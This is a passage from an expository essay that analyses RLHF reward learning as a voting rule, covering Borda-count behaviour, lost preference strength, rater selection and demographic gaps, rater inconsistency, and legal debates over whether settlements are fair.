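Only the gap between the scores matters. The formula gives 50 percent when the scores are equal, 73 percent when a leads by 1 and 95 percent when it leads by 3. The loss for each comparison is the same cross-entropy penalty as for the offensive comments earlier:

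−log P(chosen answer over rejected answer).

If a's score is 1 higher than b's, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose a and 1.31 when the rater chose b. If 80 of 100 raters choose a, training moves the predicted chance of choosing a to 80 percent, which requires a score difference of log(80/20), or about 1.39. In effect, the formula treats the other 20 raters as people with the same values who happened to choose differently. That is reasonable if those raters were careless, but not if they wanted something else.

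### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when different kinds of raters contribute to one dataset and the reward model cannot tell them apart, the learned scores rank the answers by Borda count. This voting rule ranks each option by how often voters prefer it to the others. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that the training works as a voting rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral.

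Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. A colour gets a point each time a person prefers it to another colour:

- Red gets 5 points against green and 2 against blue, for a total of 7.
- Blue gets 3 points against red and 3 against green, for a total of 6.
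- Green gets 2 points against blue and none against red, for a total of 2.

Red wins, although three of the five people put blue first. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the same 15 choices gives scores of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first colour | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
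| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

No three scores can match all three percentages, so training matches each option's total instead. The actual and predicted percentages both add up to 140 for red, 120 for blue and 40 for green. As a result, the model predicts that red beats blue, although most people prefer blue.

The same thing happens with any number of answers. Training raises an answer's score as long as its predicted wins are below its actual wins, so an answer with more actual wins ends up with a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the key equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

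The theorem assumes idealised conditions, with unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random with equal probability, and a reward model that can give each answer any score without affecting the others. A small penalty on large scores keeps an answer that always wins from getting an infinite score. In a simulation close to these conditions, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned scores agreed closely with the Borda count.

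Real reward models have to score answers that no rater has seen, so they use the same parameters for every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. This can happen because the same parameters have to fit all the comparisons, and the model may rank the unanimous pair wrongly to fit the rest.

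Giving a reward model more features doesn't necessarily help it combine conflicting preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a model with few features fails to tell different answers apart, while one with many can face more disagreements that no set of scores can fit. For example, two-thirds of raters might prefer the first answer to the second, two-thirds the second to the third, and two-thirds the third to the first. In tests on three real preference datasets, an intermediate number of features often gave the lowest total error. The Borda count is therefore better seen as a rule that reward learning approximates than as an exact description of any commercial system.

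### What a choice leaves out

Suppose 80 percent of raters value answer A 2 points more than answer B, while 20 percent value B 10 points more than A. Each rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using their own values. A rater in the majority chooses A 88 percent of the time, and one in the minority almost never does. In the pooled data, A wins 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.00005, or about 70.5 percent of comparisons. The reward model then gives A a lead of log(70.5/29.5), or about 0.87. But the raters' own values favour B on average, because 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4.

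The comparison data cannot be used to distinguish this population from one in which every rater values A 0.87 points more than B. In that second population, A really is better on average, but it would also win 70.5 percent of comparisons, so the reward model would learn the same scores.

A choice between two answers records which one a rater prefers but not how strongly. Repeated choices by the same person would give some indication of strength, because people waver more when they care less. Pooling choices from different raters removes that information, since a 70–30 split could come from raters who all waver or from two groups with firm, opposing preferences. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that no method can always recover raters' average values from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data and only two answers and two raters.

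Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled scores rank answers by average value if raters' departures from the average behave like random noise that is independent and equally spread for every answer. Two groups of raters who want opposite things violate this condition.

One example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to give lower scores to answers that mention it. Most users then have slightly less to read, but a poorer student may not find out how to pay for college.

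Raters can also disagree because they received different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which raters picked the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. They tested reward models on "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4 percent of prompts, compared with 3.7 percent for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons. Training on both produced a compromise that nobody had chosen, with the harmful answer scoring higher for 25.1 percent of prompts.

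Ignoring intensity is not always a mistake. According to the same paper, serving whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The average is also meaningful only if 10 points for one person can be compared with 2 points for another, and like any mean of reported ratings, it would reward exaggeration.

The last stage of training can magnify what the reward model has learned. In the standard theory, this stage multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by e^(k × lead), where k is how strongly the developers push towards high scores. Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often. With a lead of 0.87, the trained model will give A about 70 percent of the time if k = 1, which is close to the raters' split, and about 99 percent of the time if k = 5.

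### Does the Borda count favour compromises?

Halpern and colleagues write that Borda picks the compromise that no group strongly objects to, rather than an answer with a narrower majority behind it. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example that fits this description. One group of users loves long summaries, an equally large group loves short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have an average value of 1.33 and medium ones only 1, yet the medium summary has the highest Borda count. (It wins very narrowly, with 50.3 percent of its comparisons.)

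Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) give an example with the opposite result in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. Their "voters" are questions rather than people, but the arithmetic is the same for three equally large groups of raters. The values below are one set that meets their conditions.

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
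| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C (compromise) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

C has the highest total value, and nobody dislikes it. It loses because every group ranks it second, which gives it one point per group, while A gets two points from each of two groups.

These results are consistent because Borda scores depend only on ranks. With three answers, one that everybody ranks second gets exactly the average score, so at best it ties for first place. The medium summary could win because one group ranked it first. Adding poor answers to the comparison can also help a compromise win. Suppose the raters in the table also compare two poor answers, which every group ranks below C but above its own last choice. C then gets 3 points from each group, for a total of 9, and beats A, which gets 4 + 4 + 0 = 8.

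C would also win with those 9 points if its value to each group were only 0.5, which would make it worse than A on average. So Borda can choose a good compromise, reject a good one, or choose a bad one, depending partly on which other answers the raters happened to see.

### When reward learning respects majorities

Some papers reach a more favourable conclusion about majorities. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) note that usually at most one person labels each pair of answers, so the recorded share of labelers who prefer a given answer is 0 or 100 percent. If one answer beats all the others in these recorded choices, it has the highest possible Borda count, so the reward model will rank it first.

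The same guarantee holds if several people label each pair and the developers keep only the majority's choice. Ranking by Borda count then becomes the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the colour example, blue wins two contests, red wins one and green wins none, so blue ranks first. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers reduce their data to majority choices before training.

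By contrast, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds that reward learning can violate the majority's ranking even when every pair has the same number of comparisons. The difference comes from the training data. If the data keep a 60–40 split as 60–40, a large win in one contest can offset a loss in another, as red's unanimous win over green did.

With one rater per pair, the "majority" that the theorem covers is a single person. Suppose each pair of colours is labelled by someone drawn at random from the group of five, with a new draw for each pair. Blue wins both its contests with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent, and red wins both of its contests with probability 40 percent. In the remaining 24 percent of cases, the results go in a circle and the three colours tie. The reward model's ranking always follows from the recorded choices, but red is slightly more likely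 than blue to come first.

A real reward model also learns from thousands of similar pairs, each labelled once. It will probably learn the 60–40 split from those pairs, which restores the ordinary Borda result.

### How numbers become power

The loss function counts comparisons, not people. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer A, but those who prefer B each complete three times as many comparisons. B then wins two-thirds of the comparisons and gets the higher score. Whoever recruits the raters and assigns their work therefore has some influence over the result. (Which groups' preferences actual reward models match best is a separate, empirical question.)

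The choice of answers to compare also affects which answer the reward model scores highest. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally large groups. The first values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the second values them at 3, 9 and 4, so the second answer has the highest average. If the third answer makes up 2 percent of the sampled answers and the other two share the rest equally, the second answer gets the highest score. If the third answer's share rises to 4 percent, the first answer gets the highest score, because the first two are almost tied against each other but the first beats the third in 57 percent of comparisons, while the second does so in only 52 percent. Collecting more comparisons with the same mix of answers would not change the result.

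The researchers found similar effects in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They used the responses to estimate how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each option. The Borda winner was "not too likely", although each group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average value. Moving a fifth of the sampling to different options changed the Borda winner. Because the researchers chose this question as an example and inferred the values with a model, the result shows that such reversals are possible with realistic opinions but doesn't show how common they are.

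Near-duplicate answers, which researchers call clones, can shift the result in the same way. In the five-person example, suppose red and blue are two answers to a question. With only these two, blue wins by three votes to two. The language model then writes a slightly clumsier version of the red answer, and this copy is green. Everyone prefers the original to the copy, which gives red five extra points, and red wins by 7 to 6 even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

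This could easily happen by accident, because language models often write the same answer in many forms, and someone could also do it on purpose. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others in the dataset. In a small test with one question and language models as raters, extra near-duplicates changed the scores much less under their method. Their guarantee assumes that raters choose between near-duplicates almost at random, so it would not cover the example above, in which everyone spots the clumsier version.

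Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a well-known weakness of the Borda count. If two of blue's three supporters still rank blue first but falsely say they prefer green to red, red falls to 5 points and blue wins with 6.

### How much average value can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much value users can lose to such errors. They assume each user assigns each answer a value between 0 and 1. A training method's distortion is the best average value any model could achieve divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means users might get only a quarter of the best possible average value.

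The results depend on β, which measures how consistently people choose the answer they value more. With β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3 percent of the time. If each user provides one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5.

The proof relies on a small group with intense preferences. Suppose 20 percent of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80 percent value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. At β = 5, every answer, including the special one, wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. Nothing in the data distinguishes the special answer, but its average value is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

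If nothing limits how far training can move the language model, RLHF follows the Borda count, and its distortion at β = 5 is between 2.5 and 6.4. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on the comparisons without first turning them into scores, reaches the lower limit of about 2.5.

These limits exist only because raters are inconsistent. If raters always choose the answer they value more, a slight preference produces the same label as a strong one. In that case, Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies a model can choose from.

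RLHF can do much worse when training has to keep the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose 97 percent of users value answer a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1, while 3 percent value b at 1 and the other two at 0. Because c makes up 99 percent of the sampled answers, raters mostly compare a and b with c rather than with each other. At β = 5, b beats c in 3.6 percent of comparisons and a beats c in 3.2 percent, so b gets a higher score than a. This is harmless if the model can learn to answer c. But if the original model almost never gives c, training can only shift it between a and b, and it will move from a, which has an average value of 0.19, towards b, which has an average of 0.03. Gölz and colleagues show that the loss in such cases can grow exponentially with β, and that it has no limit if developers can choose which answers are paired.

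They apply the same reasoning to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to users' choices. The leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, so its ranking could partly depend on which models it pairs.

These are worst cases, and *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply at a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that they are not typical. It finds that RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one if raters compare answers drawn from the same distribution as the original model's outputs. The remaining gap is presumably the loss that no method can avoid. When the two distributions differ, some loss is inevitable, but it stays moderate unless the difference is extreme. In the example with a, b and c the difference is extreme, since raters mostly saw an answer that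 the model almost never gave. A developer can reduce this risk by collecting comparisons of the model's own current answers, but those comparisons would not show how strong anyone's preferences are, and the result would still depend on who did the comparing.

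## Whose preferences reward models carry

### How a developer shapes the pool of raters

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on comparisons from about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) shows how much a developer decides before anyone compares two answers.

OpenAI tested applicants by having them rank sample answers and flag sensitive text. It favoured those who agreed with its own researchers, using a flexible cutoff of about 75 percent agreement. Such a test removes careless applicants, but it can also remove people with different views. Suppose 60 percent of applicants share the researchers' preference for cautious answers, and the test admits 90 percent of them but only half of the others. Then 73 percent of those hired would prefer cautious answers.

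The contractors' labels also depended on their instructions. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same person could prefer an answer in one task and reject it in the other. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so people who didn't use its products had little influence over which questions the model learned to answer.

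Contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, but usually only one person labelled each comparison, so the labels recorded almost none of their disagreements. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered the contractors' questions, so they had the final say over what counted as a good answer. A developer can also drop raters afterwards for disagreeing too often. This could have happened to D and E, the two raters who recognised the coded insults.

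Reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted the other contractors' choices with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for the contractors they were trained on, so the models had learned more than individual quirks. But a test within one pool of contractors cannot reveal a preference that the whole pool shares.

Outsiders usually know less about who labeled the data for newer reward models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) points to limited documentation of who labels most of the data. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang et al., 2025) says that developers control who gives feedback but often leave that choice undocumented.

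### Written principles and AI graders

Developers have replaced some of the raters' judgments with those of a language model following written principles. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a language model reads two answers and picks one according to a principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. These choices replace human judgments of harmlessness in the training data, while human raters still judge helpfulness. Whoever writes the principles gains influence that the raters used to have. A principle can also make the data look unanimous when raters would have disagreed.

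A published document is open to criticism, unlike a contractor's private instructions. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In *Collective alignment* (2025), the company reported comparing the document with the views of more than 1,000 people. It adopted only some of the changes their answers suggested, so the public could influence the document but the company had the final say.

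Someone or something also has to interpret the document. If the interpreter is a language model, a developer might try to represent different groups by telling it whose view to take. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) tested this with a small model that rated the safety of images. With no group named, its ratings barely correlated with human ratings (0.01 to 0.03, where 1 means the same ranking). When the prompt named a group, such as Asian women of Generation X, the correlation rose to between 0.22 and 0.25.

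The improvement was about the same size for every group, so the longer prompt may just have made the model a better rater in general. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found something similar for politeness. When the prompt named no group, AI judges gave an average rating of 0.38, while people gave 0.58. Naming a group tended to raise the ratings and bring them closer to the human ones. But only 5 of 11 groups' ratings moved in the direction in which the group differed from people overall, about what guessing would achieve. On offensiveness, the judges whose ratings rose most lost the most agreement with the groups they were supposed to represent.

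### Whose opinions reward models match

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven public reward models with American opinion surveys covering 493 questions and 60 demographic groups. Elle had each model score every possible answer, converted the scores into percentages, and measured how close these were to each group's answers.

The reward models differed in how well they matched people overall, but they ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. Telling the reward models which group to represent did not reliably improve the match, and most of them matched better without such a prompt.

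The method may explain part of this pattern. Suppose a reward model gives two answers the same score, which converts to 50 percent each. A group that splits 55–45 gets a match of 0.95, while one that splits 90–10 gets only 0.60. Groups whose members disagree with each other will therefore look better represented. People with extreme political views probably agree with each other more than most groups do, which could be one reason they ranked badly.

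Li and colleagues used choices between chatbot answers instead of survey questions. Their data came from PRISM, in which about 1,500 people around the world talked to chatbots and scored the replies. For nine reward models, the researchers calculated how often each model rated the user's preferred reply highest. They then calculated the gap between the user groups with the highest and lowest agreement rates.

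| Groups compared by | Smallest gap among the nine models | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 points | 5.6 points |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |

The gaps are largest for religion, partly because of how they are measured. Each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group, which tends to grow with the number of groups, and some religions had few members in the data. One reward model's 10.1-point gap between religions could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.22). The evidence is stronger for location and ethnicity, where the gaps were smaller but statistically significant for eight and nine of the models, respectively.

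Even a reliable gap between groups may not come from different preferences. Each PRISM participant had their own conversations, so one group may have asked questions that any reward model would do worse on. Giving every group the same questions and answers would remove this problem.

Dialect is easier to isolate, because researchers can change a text's wording without changing its meaning. Mire and colleagues took 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models score the better answer higher, and used rule-based software to translate them from mainstream American English into African American Language. All 17 reward models were less accurate on the translations, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one example, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher in the mainstream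 version, but scored a reply that gave the number higher in the translated version.

All 17 models also scored mainstream texts higher than their translations into African American Language, and they scored mainstream replies higher even when the user had written in the dialect. The lower scores could reflect the dialect itself or clumsy translation. In an earlier validation of some of the translation rules, speakers of the dialect rated the naturalness of the results at only 3 out of 5. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 texts by human writers, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher, and two showed no clear difference. This test has weaknesses too, because the texts were mostly social media posts without a prompt. The loss of accuracy is better evidence of a problem than the lower scores. It is also unclear what speakers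 want, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 24 reward models on pairs of sentences in which one fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. Models with higher RewardBench scores more often avoided stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender, the correlation was −0.37 and not statistically significant.

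An overall score can hide these differences. The table shows results, converted from the paper's log-odds, for Skywork-8B, one of the highest-scoring models of its size.

| Type of stereotype | How often the model preferred the sentence that contradicts it |
|---|---|
| Religion | 60% |
| Race | 57% |
| Occupation | 42% |
| Gender | 36% |
| All pairs | 49% |

The total of 49 percent looks neutral only because the biases cancel out. The figure for religion comes from just 78 pairs and could be chance. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the reverse. But a second test, which swapped male and female pronouns, often gave different results. One model showed almost no bias on this second test but had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes among the five models the paper examined closely.

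Avoiding stereotypes is not always a sign of quality either. In 56 percent of pairs, InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes the most of those five, preferred an irrelevant sentence to a stereotypical one that fitted the context. This preference reversed when the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, so the result depends heavily on the test's wording.

### What happens when researchers change one thing

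These gaps could come from the raters, their instructions, the test or the base model (the language model that developers turn into a reward model). Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the link between RewardBench scores and avoiding racial and religious stereotypes disappeared when they compared reward models built on the same family of base models. This suggests the base model matters, but families also differ in age, size and training data.

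Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They built one reward model on Meta's Llama and another on Google's Gemma, using the same settings and the same set of about 77,000 comparisons. Each model then scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma version favored words about relationships. The original language models already differed in the same way.

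The gap narrowed during training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. In other runs, roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed the difference between Llama and Gemma but did not close the gap between either of them and a third base model, Qwen. Christian and colleagues also report that a separate study, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), found a lasting effect of the base model. That study combined two base models with two sets of feedback and two training algorithms.

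Two reward models can encode different values even when they are trained on data from the same people. The main limitation is that these tests mostly used single words. A preference for "freedom" over "love" may reveal little about how a reward model would score two paragraphs of medical advice. That preference also doesn't correspond to the views of any demographic group.

Other researchers kept the base model fixed and changed the raters. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies to one set of prompts about gender. They trained separate copies of seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'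 ratings. Copies trained on White and Black raters' ratings differed by 4.7 points on the same measure, and those trained on women's and men's ratings differed by 3.4 points on toxicity.

The raters therefore made a difference, though a fairly small one. People within each group also disagreed a lot. Their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect, so no copy learned a single "conservative" or "female" view. The developers' choices seem to have mattered at least as much. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by about 53 percent more than training on the majority vote.

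In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether a more representative group of raters would bring a model closer to public opinion. They drew a panel of 145 PRISM participants that matched the American population on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. They also tried keeping all the participants and weighting each one by the chance of being chosen for such a panel. If a pool has 100 young people and 20 older ones, and a panel needs ten of each, a young person has a 10 percent chance of selection and an older person has a 50 percent chance, so the older person's comparisons count five times as much.

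The researchers judged the resulting models against a 75-clause constitution that another representative American panel had helped write. Models trained on the panel ranked first, and the weighted version also beat ordinary training on the full pool. However, the main experiments used only one randomly drawn panel, and another might have done better or worse. Both new methods also gave each person equal weight before any adjustment for representation, regardless of how many comparisons they had made. If ordinary training did not, some of the improvement could come from limiting the influence of prolific raters.

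Ali and Sana's teams both trained language models directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a reward model before and after developers added 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness to its training data. The earlier version matched the human choice in 57 percent of those comparisons, and the later version in 74 percent. In 8 percent, the earlier version matched the human choice but the later one did not. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because no set of scores can satisfy raters who contradict each other. Some of the human choices may also have been mistakes. When GPT-4 judged the pairs where neither version had matched the human choice, it picked that choice only 34 percent of the time.

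These experiments show that different raters produce different models and that the base model also matters. They do not show how much each contributed to the gaps found by Elle, Li or Mire. Li and colleagues suggest that raters are concentrated in a few regions, and Mire and colleagues suggest that training data contain too little African American Language. Both explanations are plausible, but testing them would require retraining the same reward models with different raters or more examples of the dialect.

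Developers clearly have the power to choose raters, write instructions and settle disputes. The claim that reward models inherit inequalities of power is an inference, because none of these studies tested whether developers' use of that power caused the measured gaps by comparing reward models trained under different degrees of developer control. Elle's results also don't fit a simple version of the claim, since poorer and less educated Americans were among the best matched. That may reflect the method, but it is a reason not to assume that the most powerful groups always get the closest match.

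### Whether raters have stable preferences

All of this assumes that raters have preferences for a model to learn. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and can answer differently when asked again months later. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many raters have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are more concerned about judgments of harm, political neutrality and other contested values.

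Some PRISM participants scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs of these scores, or 20 percent, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

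The researchers examined 44 cases in which the texts were identical but the scores differed by 15 points or more. They classified 25 as having no real preference behind them, like the ratings of the greeting, and 14 as preferences that people had made up on the spot. They attributed only one to a genuine but unsettled opinion. The cases were chosen for their inconsistency, so these proportions do not mean that most ratings in PRISM have no real preference behind them.

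A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. For pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, about 29 percent of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100, and a differently worded request of the same kind at 0. The paper reports that 36 percent of similar pairs received inconsistent ratings, but this overstates the inconsistency because more than half of the observations came from pairs that the researchers thought deserved different ratings.

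The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, so this inconsistency is not random noise that would largely average out over many raters. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. A developer who removed them to improve the data would also make the model stricter.

Ghafouri and colleagues do not claim that the stricter labels are better, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. Unlike someone who uses the whole scale, someone who rates nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 cannot be inconsistent by 15 points. A filter for consistency might therefore favour people who rate almost everything as harmful. The researchers found that demographic and ideological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter probably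 wouldn't remove any one social group, though it could still remove a particular point of view.

Repeating a small sample of questions would help developers find unstable answers and would cost little. It would not reveal raters who understand the question differently. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will answer consistently, and the reward model will be trained as if they disagreed about the same thing.

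## When a compromise is the right thing to learn

In the earlier example, a claimant without a lawyer settles a $100,000 claim for $46,000, although a court would award $60,000 on average. A model trained on many such files will predict $46,000 for the next claimant of this kind. An insurer setting money aside for open claims should use that prediction, because it will probably pay $46,000. If it reserved $60,000 for each of 1,000 such claims, it would set aside $14 million more than it needed.

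Suppose the next claimant asks the same model what the insurer owes for the injury. Then $46,000 is no longer a good answer, because it includes a deduction for trial costs and weak bargaining. The claimant could also sensibly ask what claims like this usually settle for, and $46,000 would be right again, because the right answer depends on the question rather than on who asks it.

If an insurer shows a forecast to adjusters as a recommended offer, as insurers did with Colossus, the forecast can also become a standard without anyone deciding that it should.

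The insurer owes the $46,000 in the first settlement because the two people who signed it created that debt by agreeing to it. It is harder to say what the insurer owes the next claimant, who was not part of that agreement.

### Three roles for raters

People who rate chatbot answers can also be answering different questions. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers give raters three roles, usually without saying which one they mean. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence of facts about the world or about what a community thinks. Or they may exercise authority, deciding on the public's behalf how the system should behave. Each role calls for a different procedure.

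| Role | Suitable raters | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to answer as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' answers or with each other | One answer is usually enough |
| Evidence about the world | People with relevant knowledge | See whether raters agree | One answer is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Don't use agreement or the designers' answers | Keep the percentages |
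| Authority | A random, representative group | Don't use agreement or the designers' answers | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Suppose 60 of 100 raters call an answer harmful and 40 do not. If their job is to judge as the designers would, at least 40 of them have misjudged what the designers think. The majority label is an easily obtained guess at the designers' view, and the designers may overrule it at any time.

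If raters split 60–40 on a factual question, the split indicates doubt. The majority is probably right if the raters are independent and better than chance, but an average may be useless. If half of a group of doctors say the dose should be 5 milligrams and half say 50, the mean is 27.5, which none of them would prescribe. If the labels are meant to record a community's views, the 60–40 split is the finding, and a majority label would discard it.

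If the raters have authority, the 60–40 result is a decision rather than a measurement, so it can be unfair but not inaccurate. This is the only role in which a compromise counts because of who reached it.

Authority is also the hardest role to establish. Coyne thinks a single rater has none, but that a group might acquire some if it is representative and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. One objection is that the developer hires the raters and writes their questions. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then leave them to decide. That reply is fair in principle, but a developer that can discard the results has not delegated any authority. For example, OpenAI adopted only some of the changes that its public consultation suggested, so the participants' role was advisory.

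Majority rule needs a defence too. Coyne mentions the argument that people have reason to accept losing one vote if they have other chances to win. Suppose a panel of 100 people makes 100 decisions, each by 60 votes to 40. If different people are in the minority each time, everyone can expect to be on the winning side about 60 times. But if the same 40 people are always in the minority, they never win, and the argument gives them no reason to accept the results.

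Real projects often mix the roles. According to Coyne, Anthropic let the raters for an early assistant interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which suggests it wanted their independent judgment. But it also ran a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which made their judgments less independent. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could read this as asking for company policy, a personal opinion or the public's view. Some of the disagreement in such data may therefore come from people answering different questions.

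Coyne recommends choosing the role separately for each kind of question. Designers may decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, while people with medical knowledge should judge a dosage. Whether repeating a popular song's offensive words is itself offensive depends on what the community thinks.

The most debatable example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American election or refuse to answer. Coyne would let a representative group decide, because refusing raises a question of democratic legitimacy even though the winner is a matter of fact. But if the group voted for refusal, the chatbot would withhold a fact that no vote can change. The case for giving the group this authority seems stronger when the question has no factual answer.

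### The dispute over settlement

Legal scholars have argued for decades about how much an agreement can justify. In *Against Settlement*, Fiss (1984) compared civil settlements to plea bargains and called settlement "a capitulation to the conditions of mass society". Part of the disagreement is about the word "settlement". *Three Things To Be Against* (2010) notes that some enthusiasts use it to mean simply "agreement", so opposing settlement sounds to them like opposing autonomy.

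Fiss argued that a difference in wealth between the parties affects a settlement. A poorer plaintiff may lack the information to predict what a court would decide, and may need the money too urgently to wait for a decision. The plaintiff may also be unable to pay for a trial, especially if the defendant can raise the cost by demanding documents. Settling does not avoid this cost, because the defendant can anticipate it and lower the offer, as in the settlement formula. Fiss thought lawyers who work for a share of the award were only a limited help, because the plaintiff then depends on their willingness to invest in the case.

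Fiss also thought that courts exist both to end disputes and to give effect to public values. He wrote that settling a lawsuit over school segregation "might secure the peace, but not racial equality".

Andrew McThenia and Thomas Shaffer replied in 1985 from a religious point of view. They defended settlement as a way to reconcile people whose relationship a dispute has damaged, and they denied that this meant choosing peace over justice. A court can decide which of two neighbours was right without making it easier for them to live next door to each other.

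Menkel-Meadow (1995), in *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?*, put more weight on consent. People who settle can choose terms that a court could not order, such as an apology or a new contract. They can also apply moral or religious principles that matter more to them than the law does. Sometimes a compromise later becomes law, as joint custody between divorcing parents did.

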